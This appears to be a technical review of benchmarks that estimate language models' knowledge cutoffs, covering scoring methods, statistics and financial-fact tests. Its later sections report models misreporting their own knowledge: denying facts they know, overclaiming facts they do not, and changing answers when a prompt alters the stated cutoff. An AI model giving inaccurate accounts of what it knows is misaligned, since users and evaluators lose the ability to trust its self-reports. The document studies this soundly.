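Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops may reflect different stages of training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, might have learned from a large collection of text up to early 2023 and then from a smaller amount of newer material. Its monthly scores offer some support for this, since they fell to 0.54 for April 2024 but rose to 1.21 for November, just before the final drop. The scores would not recover if the model simply knew less about each successive month. Adding recent text late in training could explain the rise, but Anthropic would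 have to disclose the dates of its training stages to confirm this.

The idea is less convincing as a general explanation. In the paper, 13 of the 35 models have a drop dated between 12 and 26 February 2023. These models come from nine developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage at almost the same point. Many of them could have used a shared source of text whose volume fell in early 2023, but the paper does not identify one.

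Harder questions probably explain part of the coincidence. Most models did unusually badly on questions from March 2023, including models that did well on questions about later events. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 1.71 in February to 1.11 in March, then rose to 1.54 by May. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 1.61 to 1.11 and also rose to 1.54. Scores also dipped in August 2021, when Grok-4's fell from 1.77 to 1.36 before rising to 1.79 the next month. Since the scores rose again so quickly, the simplest explanation is that the questions for those months were harder.

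One month of hard questions cannot explain why some models' scores stayed lower afterward. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.16 in 2021, 1.15 in 2022 and 1.16 in 2023, while Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.31 in 2022 to 1.03 in 2023. If all the later questions had been much harder, DeepSeek-V3.1's average should have fallen too. Hard questions in March could still affect the date of a drop, because a model whose scores were falling gradually would show its clearest drop in that month.

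Abstentions are another possible cause, and the published figures allow a simple test. If an abstention scores 0, the average score on the questions a model attempted is

average score ÷ (1 − abstention rate)

For Claude Sonnet 4, this is 1.25 ÷ 0.713 = 1.75 before February 2023 and 0.93 ÷ 0.532 = 1.75 afterwards. The answers it attempted were as good after the drop as before, so the whole decline came from attempting fewer questions. The model may have lacked more of the facts or been more cautious about recent events, and this calculation cannot distinguish between the two.

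The same test gives a different result for gpt-oss-120b. Its score on attempted questions fell from 0.77 to 0.28 at its only drop, so its answers got worse. Abstentions can't explain Gemma 3 27B's early drop either. The model abstained on 14% of all questions, and almost all of those were from after May 2024. It still attempted nearly every question from 2023, but its answers were less accurate.

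For some models, the February 2023 drop is the start of their final decline. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.54 for January 2023, 0.61 for March, 0.21 for June and 0 for October. PELT placed drops in February and September, but the monthly scores look more like a single decline over about eight months.

The early drops therefore probably have several causes, even when their dates match. Claude Sonnet 4 answered many questions about 2024 correctly, so February 2023 should not be treated as its knowledge horizon. The drop at that date still matters, because the model was less likely to answer questions about 2023 or 2024 than questions about 2022.

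### Using a single threshold

CutoffBench, another public benchmark, identifies a single transition for each model, which gives one date that is easier to compare than a list of drops. According to Pęzik and colleagues, it scores answers to questions about sports and financial data as right or wrong and uses a threshold to find the cutoff. Sports results and market figures come in much the same form every week, so question difficulty may vary less than it does with news. However, the test covers only two subjects and cannot show a period of partial knowledge.

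A threshold also needs a rule for scores that fall and then recover. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge is taken to end when its monthly score falls below half of its early average of 1.25. This is an illustration, not CutoffBench's own rule. The score first falls below that level in March 2024, rises above it from May to December, and falls below it for good in January 2025. Using the first crossing instead of the last would make the model's knowledge look ten months older.

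## How precise the date is, and how it varies by subject

*FinCutBench*, a financial test by Li and colleagues, also gives each model a single date, but it estimates how much that date depends on the choice of questions. The choice hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, but a different selection could easily have moved Claude Haiku 4.5's date by several months.

### Dating each fact

The test contains 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each of the 45 months from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in English and concern the US market, and half are in Chinese and concern the Chinese market. Each month's questions are split equally among four subjects. These examples come from the set for August 2024:

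| Subject | What the question asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and policy | US consumer price inflation over the year to July 2024 | 2.9% |
| Industries and supply chains | Retail sales of new energy cars in China in July 2024 | 878,000 |
| Market movements | The day in August 2024 when the S&P 500 had its lowest close | 5 August |
| Individual assets | The return on COSCO Shipping shares from 1 to 30 August 2024 | −5.6% |

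A question belongs to the month in which its answer became public, which is why two questions about July are in the August set.

When a Chinese monthly statistic has no exact publication date, the researchers assume it is public by the end of the following month. For US statistics, they use archived versions of a Federal Reserve database, which show the figures as they stood before later revisions. They add questions about prices to a month's set only after trading for the period has finished. Facts about policy and industry come mostly from securities analysts' reports, and the researchers leave out the analysts' opinions and forecasts.

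Some facts may still have circulated through professional channels before the month assigned to the question. A model could then have learned them from earlier text, which would make its measured date slightly too late.

### Checking the questions

Software generated 130 of each month's 200 questions from data and checked the answers with a separate calculation. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the other 70 from the analysts' reports. The same model then checked each question against the evidence in a fresh conversation. A question had to have the right month, matter to financial analysis, depend on new information, have clear supporting evidence, and offer four plausible options with only one correct answer.

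Three human reviewers then examined 126 of the finished questions based on reports, and at least two of them accepted each one. Li and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 97.04% to 100% for the share of usable questions, calculated with the Wilson method, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning, also uses for its accuracy scores. Unlike the simplest formula, this method does not give a margin of error of zero when every question passes. But the reviewers also accepted all 42 first drafts they saw, so the review could not show how well the automated checks catch bad questions. The review also covered only three of the 45 months.

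GPT-6.1 Sol wrote some of the questions, but the results suggest that this did not seriously favor other GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 on both these questions and the ones generated by software. Accuracy also declined on all three types of source (reports, economic indicators and market data) for Sol, Astra and DeepSeek's model.

### Correcting for guesses

Each model answers every question three times, in separate conversations, and the researchers average the results. In the main test, the model must choose one of four options. When the researchers also let GPT-6 Astra reply "IDK" to questions from January to September 2026, it abstained 96.4% of the time, and its overall accuracy fell from 53.8% to 3.5%. A coverage curve drawn from those replies would mostly reflect Astra's willingness to answer.

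Forced answers include lucky guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on facts from February, but a model that knew nothing would score about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

and solving for k gives

k = (a − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

On this assumption, Haiku 4.5 knew about 16% of the January answers and 3% of the February ones.

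*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of guessing to study medical and dental exams with five options per question. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the correction for guessing to a 1924 rule that subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones. With four options, the fraction is a third. A score of 37% on 200 questions means 74 right and 126 wrong, so the corrected score is 74 − 42 = 32, or 16% of 200. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand audiovisual art, corrects its scores the same way.

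The correction's weakness is that it assumes all guesses are blind. Suppose a model can always rule out two of the four options but cannot choose between the other two. It will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. Kanzow and colleagues expect most exam takers to have such partial knowledge. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) warns that language models may also pick up clues from how the options are written. The figures of 16% and 3% are therefore better for comparing the two months than for estimating how much Haiku 4.5 knew.

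The correction does not change the date of the horizon. It applies the same linear rule to every month's score, so the curve still falls at the same point. But it enlarges errors, since one percentage point of accuracy becomes 1.33 points of estimated knowledge.

### How much one month can show

The 200 questions for a month are a small sample of everything that became public, and another 200 would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluators should measure this kind of uncertainty and report it with their results. For an accuracy a on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

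1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

This gives a margin of 6.7 percentage points for Haiku 4.5's January score and 6.2 for its February score. The drop between them is 9.8 points, with a margin of 9.1, so the true drop could be anywhere from less than one point to almost 19. The real margins may be slightly smaller because each score averages three answers per question.

The drop barely exceeds its margin, and it is one of 18 month-to-month changes in the 19 months the researchers examined. Even if Haiku 4.5's knowledge had stayed constant throughout, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one drop this large. The drop is therefore weaker than the modest evidence that a planned comparison of only those two months would have provided.

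Adding questions reduces the margin of error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. In exam simulations by Pink and colleagues, an examinee whose knowledge was five points below the pass mark passed 9% of the time even after 300 questions.

### From monthly scores to a date

Li and colleagues therefore combine months before they look for a date. They start with the month of the model's release and the 12 months before it, and try every way of splitting them into an earlier and a later period of at least two months each. A split counts as a decline only if the earlier period's average is higher than both 25% and the later period's average by more than chance can reasonably explain.

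They measure this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If the averages for two periods with N₁ and N₂ questions differ by d, the probability of a gap at least that large without a real decline is no more than

p = exp(−2d² ÷ (1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

For Haiku 4.5's drop from January to February 2025, d is 0.098 and each month has 200 questions, so p is about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a decline. If its average for the ten months up to January were 6.5 points higher than its average for the nine months from February, the gap would be smaller but would rest on 3,800 questions. Then p would be about 0.0003, or about 0.005 after correcting for the 16 possible divisions tried. The researchers report a corrected value of 0.00544 for Haiku 4.5, so the evidence of a decline comes from the longer periods rather than from the drop in a single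 month.

If the first 13 months don't give a usable result, the researchers add six earlier months and try again. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm, so the researchers lower the threshold for p each time, from 0.025 to 0.0083 and then 0.0042. The thresholds add up to at most 0.05. Haiku 4.5 needed two attempts.

Once they have found a decline, the researchers fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight fall and a low plateau. LLMLagBench's algorithm, PELT, by contrast, looks only for sudden shifts. If H is the high level, L the low level, S the last month at the high level and B the first month at the low level, the fitted accuracy for a month t between S and B is

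L + (H − L) × (B − t) ÷ (B − S)

The researchers try every allowed pair of months for the Transition Start (S) and the FinCut Boundary (B) and keep the pair that best fits the scores. For Claude Haiku 5.5, S is October 2025 and B is June 2026, so the fitted curve is halfway down in February 2026. For Haiku 4.5, S is January 2025 and B is February 2025.

The low plateau must contain at least two months. The researchers repeat the fit with a minimum of three months and accept the dates only if neither moves by more than a month. They also reject a fit if the fall starts at the earliest date allowed, because that leaves too little of the high plateau to measure.

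The Boundary marks the end of the decline, so the Transition Start is a better guide for someone who needs facts the model recalls reliably.

A model can still know some answers after the Boundary. The researchers estimate the low plateau from the scores instead of fixing it at 25%, the score expected from random guessing. After correcting for guessing, a model with a low plateau of 40% would still know about 20% of the answers. Good guesses based on older knowledge could also keep the plateau above 25%.

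The length of the low plateau also limits how late a Boundary can be. GPT-5.6 Sol's last month of questions is July 2026, when OpenAI released it, so the latest Boundary the fit could give is June. That is the Boundary it gave, but Sol's accuracy might have continued to fall after June.

### How stable the dates are

Li and colleagues repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 resamples to see how much a date depends on the choice of questions. For each resample, they draw 50 questions at random, with replacement, from each month's 50 questions on each subject, so some questions count more than once and others drop out. A date that changes a lot between resamples depends heavily on a few questions.

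The researchers report how many resamples give a Boundary at all and the range that contains the middle 90% of those Boundaries. They call a range tight if it spans six months or less and wide if it spans more.

| Model | Boundary | Resamples with a Boundary | Resamples with the same Boundary | Middle 90% of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | June 2026 | 100% | 97.4% | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | June 2026 | 96.2% | 58.2% | June to July 2026 |
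| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | 99.6% | 64.9% | March to July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 90.2% | 32.9% | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 99.9% | 68.7% | March to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | March 2026 | 100% | 72.0% | February to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | December 2025 | 99.6% | 15.3% | February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | April 2025 | 100% | 23.9% | February to July 2025 |
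| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 89.6% | 45.7% | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 7.2% | None | None |

GPT-6 Astra has the most stable date. Its accuracy fell by about 50 points between the first and last four months of its test period, so replacing some of the questions hardly affects where the fall ends.

Qwen3.5-122B's Boundary of December 2025 is imprecise. Nearly every resample shows a decline, but the decline ends in that month in only 15.3% of them, and the range covers almost a year. The larger Qwen3.5-397B, which Alibaba released eight days earlier, has a Boundary of April 2025. The eight-month gap is probably mostly noise, because April is well within the smaller model's range, and on questions about the economy and policy the two models' Boundaries are only a month apart, in March and April 2025.

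A tight range can still leave the exact month uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's range counts as tight, but the Boundary fell at least two months before June in just over half of its resamples. Haiku 4.5's Boundary is the same month that Anthropic gives as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff, but its range is wide, and fewer than half of its resamples gave that month.

Qwen3.5-4B has no date because the researchers found no significant decline in any period they tried, up to the full 39 months from January 2023 to March 2026. The model probably scored close to the 25% floor throughout, which left little room to decline. Even Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger model, averaged only 28% to 29% in the months around its release.

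The formula for p shows why such a model is hard to date. Suppose it knows 5% of the facts from earlier months and none from later months. Its accuracy will fall by 3.75 points, from 28.75% to 25%. With two periods of about equal length, the test needs a gap of roughly 7 points to detect a decline in the first 13 months of questions, or about 5 points over all 39. The test would therefore probably miss this decline, even though the model's knowledge falls to zero.

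Resampling also misses some kinds of error. If all the questions for one month are unusually difficult, every resample will have the same problem. The curve may have the wrong shape, since real knowledge need not decline in a straight line between two plateaus. Both limitations, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, mean the true uncertainty is probably greater than the ranges suggest.

### Whether the later questions were harder

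A model's accuracy can fall because the questions get harder, as probably happened with LLMLagBench's news questions from March 2023. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Alibaba released these models before any of the months in the comparison, so the models could not have learned any of the answers. If their accuracy fell too, the later questions were probably harder to guess.

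The table compares average accuracy in the first and last four months of each model's initial test period.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall for the older models | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 points | 3.9 points | 46.3 (42.2 to 50.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.8 points | 3.3 points | 43.5 (39.2 to 47.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.8 points | 4.5 points | 30.3 (26.1 to 34.4) |
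| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.9 points | 3.7 points | 10.2 (6.3 to 14.0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.1 points | 3.9 points | 6.2 (2.0 to 10.5) |

Harder questions clearly cannot explain the large falls for Astra, Sol and DeepSeek's model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, the older models' fall is more than a third as large as its own. The comparison may also understate the effect of difficulty, because the older models generally score close to 25%, and harder questions can barely lower their scores but could lower a more knowledgeable model's score further.

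The comparison includes neither Claude Haiku model. This matters most for Haiku 4.5, because its decline is small enough that a modest change in difficulty could account for much of it.

### Dates by subject

A model's knowledge may end at different times for different subjects, and the overall Boundary combines them. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the Boundary is March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for the economy and policy. The researchers found no decline for individual assets.

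| Model | Economy and policy | Industries and supply chains | Market movements | Individual assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | August 2026 (latest possible) | June 2026 | March 2026 | No decline found |
| GPT-6 Astra | July 2026 | June 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (latest possible) | March 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 (latest possible) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | August 2026 (latest possible) | July 2026 | April 2026 | Decline found, but no reliable date |
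| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | No decline found | No decline found | No decline found |
| Qwen3.8-27B | March 2026 | No decline found | No decline found | No decline found |

For every model in the table, economic and policy news has the latest Boundary or is tied for the latest. One plausible reason is that far more people write about inflation or an interest-rate decision than about the exact day an index had its lowest close. Economic statistics also tend to change gradually, so a model that has learned the figures for May might predict June's well.

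Guessing of this kind could explain why Haiku 5.5's Boundary for the economy and policy is August, two months later than the June 2026 date Anthropic gives for the end of the model's training data. However, August is also the latest date the fit could return for questions that stop in September, so it is poor evidence that the model learned anything from July or August.

For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8, the economy and policy is the only subject with a detectable decline, and its date matches the overall Boundary of March 2026. The other subjects may lack dates because of floor effects.

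Dates for separate subjects are also less precise, because each subject has only 50 questions a month. At an accuracy of 35%, the margin of error for one month is about 13 points, twice the margin with 200 questions. This imprecision can make dates inconsistent, as the separate results for the two markets show. Haiku 5.5's Boundary is March 2026 on the Chinese questions and May on the American ones, but June on the two sets combined. If all three dates were exact, the combined decline could not end later than the declines in both markets.

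A model can score higher on one set of questions and still have an earlier date for it. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64.4% on the American questions and 54.4% on the Chinese ones, but its Boundary was March 2026 for the American questions and June 2026 for the Chinese. The researchers cannot tell whether language or subject matter causes such differences, because the questions about China are all in Chinese and those about the United States are all in English.

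### Whether the date matters in other tasks

Li and colleagues also tested whether models did worse on other financial tasks after the models' Boundary. In one experiment, four models received past price data for 30 assets and sorted the assets into groups with high, medium and low expected returns for the coming month. A model that has memorized what happened has an advantage. Each model's score was the rank correlation between its groups and the actual returns, minus the same correlation for the older Qwen2.5-72B in that month.

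On American assets, the average relative score fell by 0.331 between the months before the Transition Start and those after the Boundary (statistically significant, p = 0.0049). On Chinese assets, it fell by only 0.051 (not significant). Lost knowledge alone does not easily explain the American result. Without knowledge of the outcomes, the newer models should have done about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, but their average score after the Boundary was 0.284 lower. For three of the four models, the later period was July to September 2026, so unusual market conditions in those months could have affected the result.

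The earnings experiment separates recall from forecasting more clearly. The researchers asked the same four models for the earnings per share of 50 large US companies in particular quarters. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. The table compares recall of results disclosed before each model's Transition Start with recall of results disclosed after its Boundary. On GPT-5.6 Sol's questions, Qwen2.5-72B's recall fell from 13.33% to 4.00%. Sol's recall fell by 46.67 points more than Qwen's, with a 95% interval of 30.33 to 62.67.

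| Model | Recall before the decline | Recall after the Boundary | Extra fall compared with Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.33% | 31.33% | 46.67 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.67% | 25.33% | 16.33 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.67% | 13.67% | 3.00 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.33% | 29.67% | 0.67 points |

Only the extra falls for Sol and its sister model Luna were statistically significant. Haiku 5.5's recall fell by almost 11 points, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell by 10 points on the same questions, so Haiku 5.5's Boundary did not match a measurable loss of earnings knowledge in this test.

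To test forecasting, the researchers gave the models a company's financial results and guidance from before each quarter began, and asked them to predict the company's earnings for that quarter. They measured the error as a share of the company's stock price. Sol's average error rose from 0.14% for the earlier quarters to 0.30% for the later ones, while Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 0.19% to 0.36%. The two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.74). Using the company's earnings from the same quarter a year before as the prediction also gave larger errors in the later period, so those quarters were probably harder to predict.

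On the recall task, Sol still got 31.33% of the later results right, but some of those answers could have been estimates based on older earnings. When it forecast the same results from the supplied documents, 32.33% of its predictions were close enough to count as correct by the same standard. For the earlier results, Sol scored 87.33% on recall and 60.22% on forecasting, which is strong evidence that it had learned many of the actual figures.

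## What a model knows and what it says it knows

Li and colleagues used the figures GPT-5.6 Sol gave to work out what it knew about company earnings. Asking a model which facts it knows would be easier, but the answer often includes facts it doesn't know and leaves out facts it does.

A test can record whether a model answers correctly, whether it claims to know the answer, and what cutoff date it gives. A correct answer is evidence of what the model learned in training, but later training or a change in wording can alter the claim and the stated date without changing what the model knows.

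### Four combinations of knowing and claiming

The examples below come from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, which tested models on dated financial facts.

| Combination | Example | Effect on an estimated horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and claims to know | GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know | Supports the right date in any format |
| Knows but denies it | GPT-5 chose Intel's exact closing price for January 2021, $55.51, with the label "I do not know this value" | Can make the date too early if the test accepts abstentions |
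| Does not know but claims to | Llama 3.3 70B claimed to know 22% of the facts from after mid-2021, when its accuracy was close to guessing | Makes the date too late if the test relies on claims |
| Does not know and denies it | GPT-5 denied knowing practically all of the facts from after September 2024 | Supports the right date, although forced guesses add noise |

Denials move the horizon only if they become more common for later facts. A model that withholds 30% of the answers it knows in every month has a lower coverage curve that still falls at the same point. Pęzik and colleagues warn that post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after its declared cutoff, even though its pretraining data contains later text. A test that accepts abstentions would then measure the declared cutoff instead of the end of the model's knowledge.

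A single correct answer cannot show which combination applies, since GPT-5 had a one-in-four chance of picking Intel's price blindly.

### Asking about the same fact four ways

The study's benchmark, FinDendro, is for people who test forecasting models on past events. Such a test doesn't measure forecasting if the model already knows the outcomes. Researchers often guard against this by relying on the developer's stated cutoff, asking the model what it knows, or telling it to answer as if the date were earlier.

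FinDendro contains 2,226 facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. They comprise 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The researchers use each figure as first published, so a later revision cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Three tasks produce four prompts per fact, or 8,904 per model. For inflation in June 2023, the prompts are roughly as follows:

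| Task | What the prompt asks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was US inflation in June 2023? | Four values |
| Value and claim, "recall" wording | Recall US inflation in June 2023 from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Value and claim, "predict" wording | Predict US inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Assume that today is 31 May 2023, and predict US inflation in June 2023 | The same as for the "predict" wording |

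Since every denial comes with a best guess, the researchers can check whether the model had the answer anyway.

A model can easily get many of these facts right without knowing them. Repeating the previous month's value gives the correct option for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers leave those out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they average accuracy over rises, cuts and unchanged months separately. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

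### Accuracy against claims

The table gives the main results for four models, with claims from the "recall" wording.

| Model | Accuracy on the 1,340 controlled facts | Share of all 2,226 facts claimed as known | Accuracy on claimed facts | Accuracy on denied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
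| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The researchers conclude that most of these models know more than they claim. This is clearly true of GPT-5, but the first two columns make the gap look larger than it is because they cover different sets of facts. Judging by the study's other figures, GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340 controlled facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 36%, GPT-4o 29% and Llama 52%.

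After the usual correction for guessing, GPT-5 knew an estimated 67% of the facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 37%, GPT-4o 32% and Llama 22%. By these rough estimates, GPT-5 claimed to know fewer facts than it did, Llama claimed more than twice as many as it knew, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o each claimed about the right number.

A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 did only moderately better on the facts it claimed to know than on those it denied knowing. Part of that difference arises because models both know and claim to know more about some periods than others. Among facts from the same period, the difference was 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 18 for GPT-5, 28 for Llama and 39 for GPT-4o. All four differences were statistically significant, so a model's claim to know a fact is some evidence that it does.

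A model's statements about what it knows are not reliable enough to screen known facts out of a forecasting test. GPT-5's accuracy held up until the third quarter of 2024. It denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts from before that point, yet chose the right value for 75% of the ones it denied. For later facts, it was right 33% of the time. If 33% is how often GPT-5 guesses correctly without knowing, it knew about 63% of the earlier facts that it denied. A researcher who kept only the denied facts would still be testing memory to a large extent.

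These denials are not necessarily false. The models could choose only between knowing and not knowing, so one that was fairly sure of a share price might reasonably choose "I do not know". GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know, which suggests that it applied a strict standard. Its largest gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was for share prices, where it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know 5%. For interest-rate decisions, which are much less precise, all four models' claims were closer to their accuracy. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no could show how much of the gap is due to caution.

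Two small Qwen models had the opposite problem. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts, with accuracy of only 36% and 37%.

### What a change of wording does

The share of facts that a model claimed to know depended heavily on the prompt.

| Model | "Recall" wording | "Predict" wording | "Predict" wording with a past date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 39% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28% | 37% | 46% |
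| GPT-4o | 20% | 33% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 0% |

Adding the past date almost eliminated claims of knowledge from three models and increased them for DeepSeek-V3.2, but it changed no model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. With the date added, GPT-5 labelled as predictions 99% of its answers about facts from before its accuracy fell, and 82% of those answers were correct. Its accuracy on later facts was 39%. Anyone who accepted the labels would have mistaken what was mostly recall for skill at forecasting.

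The format can also affect accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 54% on the plain value question but 44% on the "predict" wording, and GPT-4o fell from 50% to 43%, while GPT-5 scored 76% on both. Blind guessing would do equally well on both wordings, since each value appears twice. Either the added claims or the word "predict" could have caused the extra errors.

### When the claims stop

The researchers also estimated when each model's knowledge ends and when its claims to knowledge end. They set the end of knowledge at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 accuracy and the accuracy expected from guessing. They set the end of claims at the last quarter in which the model claims to know facts at more than half its 2015–2020 rate. Both dates mark roughly the middle of a decline.

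| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-stated date | Declared cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

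GPT-5's dates agree closely. Llama's claims of knowledge continued for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen, and its self-stated date is later still. That date matches the declared cutoff exactly, but the match is not independent confirmation, because the model may have learned the date in post-training. On LLMLagBench, self-stated dates were often too early.

Some of these dates depend on the threshold. When the researchers moved the threshold from halfway to a third of the way up from guessing-level accuracy, the gap between knowledge and claims stayed at six or seven quarters for Llama but grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o.

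Models trained only on text from before a fixed date should provide an ideal check, because the right answer is known in advance. The researchers tried eleven such models from the TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT families, with training cutoffs between 2014 and 2022. These small models often picked the first option whatever the question, so the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to each candidate value. Accuracy was between 25% and 29% both before and after the cutoffs, and no difference was statistically significant. Because accuracy was too low to reveal a drop (a floor effect), the test doesn't show whether the method would find the right date for a larger model with a strict cutoff.

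### Where a stated date comes from

A model can confidently state a date that has little to do with its knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compared the year implied by a model's verb tenses with the year it gave when asked directly. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave very different years in reply to ten versions of the question. After supervised fine-tuning, a stage of post-training that uses example instructions and answers, it consistently gave 2023.

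To find out what caused the change, the researchers altered the fine-tuning data. When they added 200 to every number between 1000 and 9999, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed the examples that contained years, it still answered consistently, but with 2021. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to give one year, and the dates in the examples influenced which one.

A system prompt could change the stated year just as easily. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the model with the current year in its system prompt, then tried 351 years there. The model repeated the given year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7%. The gap was smaller in some other models, such as the largest Qwen3.5 model tested, where the implied year matched in 53% of cases.

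The study's questions were about the current year rather than the knowledge cutoff, but a model probably learns to state both in much the same way. This would explain why a newer model can state a later cutoff without knowing any later facts.

Fine-tuning also changed how models answered the study's questions about the latest instance of 18 recurring events. The researchers asked each question in three wordings, tested two sizes of OLMo 2 before and after fine-tuning, and graded every reply by hand. An answer counted as current if it was correct at some point in 2023, the year the training data ended.

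| Reply | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Current answer | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older answer | 81% | 16% |
| Invented answer | 15% | 5% |
| Abstention | 0% | 54% |

Fine-tuning probably taught the models few of these facts, so the untuned models may have stored current answers that they rarely gave. An untuned model continues a sentence based on patterns in its training text, and much of the text about "the most recent Summer Olympics" describes an older one. Part of the improvement could also come from the difference in format, since the untuned models completed sentences while the tuned ones answered questions. Either way, the untuned models' 4% is a poor measure of the recent facts they had learned.

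### A denial that a prompt reversed

Paleka and colleagues found a case in which changing a model's stated cutoff changed its answer. They asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. OpenAI's declared cutoff for the model was October 2023, and the model replied that it knew of no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt that gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco.

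The most obvious explanation is that GPT-4o had learned about the meeting and post-training had taught it to deny knowing about later events, but the researchers say they cannot confirm this. Reuters had reported on 5 October that the White House was planning a meeting for November, so the model could have guessed the date. A single question cannot distinguish between these explanations. A stronger test would use many unpredictable events and give the model false cutoffs far beyond its release to see how often it invents an answer.

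Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid such uncertainty when testing forecasts. Researchers can use only events from at least a few months after the declared cutoff or, more safely, only events after the model's release. For this version of GPT-4o, the second option would exclude the roughly ten months of events between the declared cutoff and the release. It excludes fewer events for models released soon after their cutoff.

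### Forced choice and permitted abstention

Forced choice would have required GPT-4o to pick a date for the meeting. This format can reveal knowledge that a model would not show if it could abstain, but it also counts correct guesses as knowledge. Allowing abstention removes many of those guesses and shows what users are likely to see, but the score then reflects both what the model knows and how readily it answers.

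Models vary widely in how willing they are to abstain or qualify an answer when they probably don't know it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions that they were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions concerned invented people and things, events after the models' cutoffs, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant detail removed. Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained or qualified its answer 86% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 28% of the time.

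A difference in basic ability does not explain this. When the researchers restored the missing details to 259 of the documents, GPT-5.4-mini answered every question correctly and no model made more than five errors. Training models to decline is a likely cause, but the study did not test this or compare the models on harder skills. People checked a sample of the replies and found that the software classifying them had missed many cautious answers and exaggerated the differences between models, so the true range is probably narrower.

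The prompt can cause abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true/false questions lowered three models' accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The models abstained on many questions they had previously answered correctly. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word had a similar effect, which is hard to explain as doubt. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice science and medical questions, and the experiment did not use dated facts.

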